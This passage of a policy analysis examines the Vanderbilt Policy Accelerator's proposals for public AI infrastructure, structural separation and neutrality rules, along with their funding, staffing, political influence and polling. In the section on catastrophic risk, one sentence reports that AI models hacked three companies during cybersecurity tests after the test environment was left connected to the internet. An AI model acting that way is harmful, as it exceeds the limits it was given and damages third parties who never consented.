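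The Act's fund is also limited. It can carry no more than $750 million, apart from the current year's appropriation, and Dodge expects it to buy "thousands" of Nvidia's H100 chips. The full $750 million would buy 18,750 chips at $40,000 each, leaving nothing for the fund's other uses. The chips would also need electricity and staff every year. Schadlow (2025), in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, found that the Act had filled gaps in emergencies but had a mixed record of lasting improvements to defence industry. The Act could start a public cloud more easily than sustain one. It remains in use, and in March 2026 Tucker and Dodge (2026), in *Trump Wields the Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*, criticised the president for using it to favour those fuels.

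### Buying data centres after a crash

Ramzanali suggests that the government could get the buildings and chips more cheaply if an AI investment bubble bursts. He thinks there may be a bubble because companies are investing trillions of dollars based on tens of billions in revenue. If it bursts, some of the specialised companies that rent out AI computing may go bankrupt, and so may the separate legal entities that others have set up to finance data centres. According to Heatmap News, the data centres would lose value as their rental income disappeared. Courts might then auction them at very low prices.

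Ramzanali proposes that Congress authorise the national laboratories and state computing programmes to buy these data centres. NAIRR could then offer the centres' computing power to researchers. He warns public buyers not to bid up the price. He opposes bailouts, and a government that overpaid would be bailing out the data centres' lenders.

Government could most easily afford the plan's public cloud after a crash, but computing would probably be plentiful and cheap then, so the cloud would do the least to lower prices. It could still give government an independent supplier and protect research that companies had stopped funding. The chips might be out of date, though, and Ramzanali cites a dispute about how quickly they lose value.

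The public cloud is one part of a broad programme. Ramzanali would also:

- restrict deals in which a chip or cloud company invests in an AI company that then buys its products;
- have the Justice Department prosecute any fraud;
- expand unemployment insurance and remove work requirements from welfare programmes;
- limit workplace surveillance and ban business models based on surveillance, such as targeted advertising;
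- create a regulator for digital markets.

He also wants a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banks. Companies that make AI models, or software that uses AI, could not own data centres or design chips. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud and its chip business. Read literally, the rule would also cover Meta's data centres, which Ramzanali's 2025 cloud bill exempted. Government could still own every layer that private companies had to separate. VPA defends this by arguing that voters and Congress can hold government to account, so the plan depends heavily on the quality of public oversight.

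### Who would run it?

Public AI needs skilled people as well as chips. Sitaraman and Eyre (2023) proposed a US Artificial Intelligence Service and included a draft of the executive order with which the president could create it. Its staff would help agencies use AI and apply existing laws to it. Congress would then create a US Technology Administration, led by a Senate-confirmed head, to coordinate all the federal technology offices. These offices employed only around 400 people, according to Foreign Policy for America's *The Government Can ‘Get It Right’ on AI* (2023), while 64 of 142 civilian agencies had experimented with algorithms by 2020.

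The model for the new service was the US Digital Service, which the Obama administration created after the failed launch of healthcare.gov. In January 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the US DOGE Service and gave it a different mission. In March it closed 18F, another office that Sitaraman and Eyre wanted to build on. The proposal would now need more rebuilding than they expected, and their choice of an executive order looks riskier, because the next president can reverse one.

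In-house experts could also make government a better buyer. In a February 2024 paper on procurement, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator warned that federal AI contracts could entrench the dominant companies and proposed ways to promote competition. In Britain, for example, the designers of Dawn, a public supercomputer at Cambridge, chose Intel chips partly to avoid dependence on Nvidia's software.

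Glenn Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, doubts that government can hire the people it needs. Lockwood works in AI infrastructure and used to be a contractor on government supercomputing. He published his notes soon after Sitaraman and Pascal's paper came out and was especially scornful of their hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff". He wrote that the best AI engineers would have to earn more than the president, and that many would still dislike the slow pace of government work.

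Lockwood's other objections are about how government builds and runs computers:

- The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation already provide large public computers through contractors, so government does not need to own every layer.
- Public supercomputers are less reliable than commercial ones for long training runs.
- A data centre full of chips could sit idle if Congress failed to pass a budget.
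- Training the most advanced models in parallel with private companies would be too expensive, even for government.

His objection about staff is the hardest to answer. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that AI use had grown quickly over three years, but staff shortages, a risk-averse culture and problems with procurement and funding were holding it back. His worry about budgets also has some support from abroad, since Britain cancelled $1.7 billion of computing projects after its 2024 election. He is less fair to Sitaraman and Pascal on partnerships, since they accept that government will sometimes need contractors and want it to have an alternative.

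VPA's later papers address some of these objections. Sitaraman and Parek concede that public options need large and sustained investment, and that public research networks would need massive scale to compete for talent. Ramzanali suggests a Digital Works Progress Administration, named after the New Deal jobs programme, to hire software developers and other knowledge workers who lose their jobs in a crash. They would work for federal, state, local and tribal governments. This might solve much of the shortage of ordinary technical staff, but the few people who can train the most advanced models would probably still have better offers.

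### Where the American programmes stand

NAIRR was still a pilot in March 2026, and the CREATE AI Act, the bill to make it permanent, was pending. FASST was waiting for funding in May 2025. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, by executive order. Argonne, one of the Energy Department's laboratories, was meanwhile training AuroraGPT, a publicly owned model meant to help scientists.

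California's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, is at an earlier stage. A September 2025 state law set up a group to design it but did not fund construction.

New York has moved faster. The state put $275 million into Empire AI, and universities and private partners added $125 million. In February 2025 the governor announced a plan for another $90 million, which would bring the total to $490 million, more than the FASST request. Empire AI works a little like a cooperative, in that member universities help pay for the cluster and outside companies cannot use it. It can give those universities an alternative to renting from Amazon or Microsoft, but it does not help start-ups that rely on those companies.

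## Influence on progressive technology policy

Several American public computing programmes resemble what VPA has asked for, but that does not mean VPA caused them. Researchers were already planning NAIRR in 2021, two years before VPA existed. VPA can show that officials have listened to it and that other groups use its wording, but the evidence that it has changed a law or government programme is much weaker.

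### Who has heard VPA

VPA took its first AI papers to Washington in the autumn of 2023. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington*, Sitaraman and his team briefed staff at the White House, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Congress. On 8 November he joined one of the AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held with outside experts. According to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer opened a forum on privacy and liability that day, so Sitaraman probably spoke there.

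His written *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman* (2023) was mostly about market structure. It compared cloud computing and models to electricity and asked Congress to consider separation, neutrality and interoperability rules. It also raised the ideas of prices set by regulators and licences for some foundation models, both of which VPA's later sample bills left out. Grace May, VPA's executive director, said that month that the centre's ideas were "gaining traction". The law school's article supports her claim with a list of meetings, which shows that officials heard the ideas but not that they acted on them.

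Lina Khan gave VPA its most prominent endorsement. Speaking at VPA's conference in June 2024, when she chaired the FTC, she called its work on AI "so enormously useful". She said it had taken 15 years for anyone to discuss applying NPU law to the previous generation of internet companies, whereas with AI the discussion had started at once. Vanderbilt's account on ExpertFile described this as an impact on the agency, but the remarks it quoted mention no case, rule or investigation. The documented borrowing is by VPA from the FTC. Ramzanali and Rajan supported their case for neutrality with an FTC investigation's finding that a cloud company had given its partner, a large AI developer, priority over a start-up when allocating scarce chips.

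Ramzanali testified to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2025. In his *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2025), he compared chips to coal, cloud computing to railways and AI models to factories. He reminded members that their committee had drafted the railway laws and that the Hepburn Act was named after a Republican member of the committee. He also asked Congress to let states keep regulating AI, shortly after the House had voted to block state AI laws. The Senate removed that ban a month later by 99 votes to 1. Many state attorneys general and others had also opposed the ban, so the testimony probably made little difference.

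Testifying is also a common form of access. Two weeks earlier, a sister subcommittee heard from the AI Now Institute, which shares many of VPA's concerns, and from Adam Thierer of R Street, who opposes much of what VPA wants, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2025).

Some of VPA's access comes from the people it hires. Ramzanali had worked for a member of the subcommittee that heard him. Stephanie Nguyen, who was the FTC's chief technologist under Khan, and Erie Meyer, who held the same post at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, were senior fellows in August 2025, according to VPA's *Our Approach*. These hires brought government experience and contacts into VPA, but they are weaker evidence of influence than if people had left VPA for government and carried out VPA's proposals there.

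### Partners and citations

VPA's closest ally is the Economic Security Project, which brought together 35 experts in April 2024 to discuss AI and economic power. The resulting report, *Building a New Political Economy for AI* (Chao 2024), recommends structural separation, interoperability and public AI infrastructure, and cites VPA's policy brief. This citation is weaker evidence of VPA's influence than one from an unconnected group would be, because Sitaraman had helped plan the meeting and the Economic Security Project was already VPA's partner in Omidyar Network's funding programme.

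In October 2024 the two organisations and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, held a workshop on public AI for about 30 people. Participants used VPA's brief and a Mozilla paper as their framework, according to the Economic Security Project's *Designing a Public AI Workshop* (2024). Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, told them that public AI was "so important", but she made no commitment in the remarks the organisers published, and her administration had less than four months left. The workshop led to VPA's study of public AI in nine countries, which the Rockefeller Foundation supported, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*.

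Harvard's Ash Center provides the clearest case of another institution adopting VPA's wording. *Policy 101*, by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, defines public AI in a sentence taken directly from Sitaraman and Pascal's security paper. The definition includes utility-style regulation of private companies as well as publicly owned infrastructure, a combination distinctive to VPA, since "public AI" could easily mean only the infrastructure.

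AI Now's overlap with VPA looks more like parallel work than influence. Its co-executive director, Amba Kak, helped plan the April 2024 meeting, but AI Now had published a long report on concentrated power in AI in April 2023, six months before VPA's first AI papers.

Neutrality for AI models also has several independent supporters. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek discussed nondiscrimination rules in a Brookings paper in September 2023, a month before VPA released its own. Ramzanali and Rajan list five other authors or groups with similar ideas, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission when it adopted net neutrality rules in 2015. Among conservatives, Joel Thayer, now a VPA fellow, called for "stack neutrality" in the *Washington Examiner* in 2021.

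Wheeler later worked with VPA. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, a May 2026 article by Ramzanali and Wheeler, called for neutrality rules "as we have each proposed", a fair description, since they had reached the same view separately. Wheeler's name probably brought the proposal more readers. The article also repeated the mistaken $37 billion figure for spending on access to models.

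### Bills and programmes

The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, listed one enacted federal AI law as of 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act deals with intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, and does not address who owns chips, cloud infrastructure or models.

VPA often points to bipartisan bills as a sign that Congress is open to its approach, but most of those bills were not written for AI. The "six bipartisan pro-competition bills" in Ramzanali's testimony came from a House investigation of digital markets that began before ChatGPT existed. Ramzanali and Rajan cite three more:

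- the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop large platforms from favouring their own products;
- the Open App Markets Act, which covers app stores;
- the AMERICA Act, which covers online advertising.

The first bill might apply to AI models, but only if the FTC and the Justice Department jointly designated a company's service as a covered platform. These bills show that some Republicans will vote to regulate large technology companies, but not that they support separating clouds from models.

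The word "neutrality" can also mislead. According to MeriTalk, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill would require federal agencies to buy ideologically neutral models and developers of high-risk systems to pay for yearly audits for political bias. A model could pass such an audit even if its owner charged competitors twice as much as other customers.

Congress spent much of the summer of 2026 on a problem other than VPA's main concern, which is what a model's owner might do to customers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft with duties for the largest AI developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In July, members of both chambers introduced bills to require testing before companies deploy powerful models, mainly out of concern about what the models might do.

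California's CalCompute is the enacted programme most likely to have a link to VPA. The Economic Security Project's Californian sister organisation was one of the sponsors of the 2025 law behind it. This connects a VPA partner to the law but does not show that VPA's papers shaped the text. In October 2026 the White House announced a Southeast Regional Superintelligence Computing Consortium with Vanderbilt University among its founding members, but the university's membership is not evidence that the government took up a VPA proposal.

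States could also act on neutrality without waiting for Congress. Ramzanali and Rajan point to California, which passed its own net neutrality law in 2018 after the federal government repealed its rules.

### What the 2023 poll found

VPA also claims public support. The polling company SSRS surveyed 1,006 people for it from 8 to 11 September 2023, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The Economic Security Project's *New Poll* (2023) summarised the main results as follows.

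| Proposal or view | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Government should build its own cloud for AI researchers instead of paying big technology companies | 81% |
| Create a team of government AI experts | 77% |
| Regulate the companies that control AI cloud computing as public utilities | 76% |
| Big technology companies should not have so much power and should not control AI | 75% |
| Create a public cloud to compete with the large companies | 73% |
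| Break up the big AI companies so that they do not control the whole sector | 68% |
| Government should have its own experts, even after hearing that outsourcing could help address "big government" | 62% |

The press release said that majorities in both parties supported each policy. The margins are large enough that sampling error cannot explain them.

The wording is a bigger concern, because several of the questions, as paraphrased in the press release, contain a reason to agree. Telling people that a break-up would stop a few companies from controlling "the entire sector" gives them an argument for it and none against. Sitaraman said that Americans were concerned about concentration "when" they learned of it, which suggests that the survey told respondents about it first. The last question in the table did include an opposing argument, and it had the lowest support. Support might have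 been even lower for a question that mentioned the cost of a public cloud, or the chance that a break-up would slow American companies.

The poll was also taken less than a year after ChatGPT came out. In his 2025 testimony, Ramzanali cited a newer poll in which eight in ten voters opposed the ban on state AI laws. That poll was about who should regulate AI, so it provides little evidence on whether people want public clouds or break-ups. The 2023 results are decent evidence that VPA's ideas sound appealing when explained favourably, but weak evidence of how people would react in a real political fight.

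### A "normal" technology and catastrophic risk

Ramzanali agrees with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal" technology. Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase to describe AI today, to predict how it will develop and to advise society on how to respond. Ramzanali draws mainly on the advice. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, a talk at an event run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, he urged his audience to break AI into its layers, find the problem in each and use policies that had worked before.

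Sitaraman and Pascal's 2024 security paper gives existential risk from AI a little more weight, calling it remote but not negligible. The two positions are compatible but lead to different priorities. Someone seriously worried about a catastrophe would not treat fair prices for start-ups as the most urgent problem in AI policy.

VPA and groups focused on catastrophic risk can still agree on several points. In his Senate statement, Sitaraman suggested licences for some foundation models and identity checks on the customers of cloud and model companies. Both measures would help a government keep dangerous systems away from criminals. The two camps also want more technical experts in government, and they don't trust companies to regulate themselves.

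VPA and people who worry about AI catastrophe are more likely to disagree about competition. VPA sees a danger in relying on one or two models, while many who worry about catastrophe fear a race in which developers cut back on safety work to stay ahead. More competitors would reduce reliance on a few models but could intensify the race. Governments can also inspect a small number of developers more easily. Separation and neutrality rules do not limit how powerful a model may become, so VPA would need other policies to deal with a race.

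Recent events have made the "normal" label harder to defend as a prediction. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). This kind of failure has no precedent in railways or telephone exchanges. The label is easier to defend as policy advice, because governments already require tests of medicines and aircraft before use. Mandatory testing of AI models would be a normal policy in that sense, and Ramzanali could support it without changing his framework.

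### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. VPA had already launched an AI Governance Project on 20 October, according to Targeted News Service.

VPA's proposals would need Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills require 60 votes to advance. Those votes could come from the populist right. Daniel Castro's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, describes an emerging alliance between progressives such as Bernie Sanders and populists such as Steve Bannon, who share a distrust of large technology companies. VPA is well placed to work with both groups because its advisers include progressives as well as Oren Cass and Julius Krein, the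 founder of the journal *American Affairs*.

Castro thinks this alliance would be a mistake. He expects it to favour moratoriums on data centres, pauses in AI development, heavy taxes on AI companies and broad regulation, including competition policy. He concedes that some of these ideas may address real problems, but thinks that together they could hold back American companies and reduce the economic benefits of AI. He would prefer a coalition of moderates in both parties who want faster adoption, more public research and help for workers moving into new jobs.

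Castro's objection fits some of VPA's proposals better than others. A forced sale of Google Cloud is the kind of restriction he opposes. But VPA's main proposals would change who owns AI infrastructure and on what terms, without pausing its development. Ramzanali's testimony asked for more research funding and wider access to AI, and a VPA paper from January 2026 proposed ways to protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, all of which Castro also wants. By grouping competition policy with pauses and moratoriums, he leaves little room for the view that competition could speed up innovation.

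President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and bills that do not pass before January, including the CREATE AI Act, will have to be reintroduced. Public computing for researchers is probably the VPA idea most likely to become law, because it already has support in both parties and resembles Trump's Genesis Mission. A neutrality rule for models would be harder to pass, though it would leave companies intact. Structural separation would force Amazon, Microsoft and Google to sell large businesses, so they would have a strong reason to fight it.
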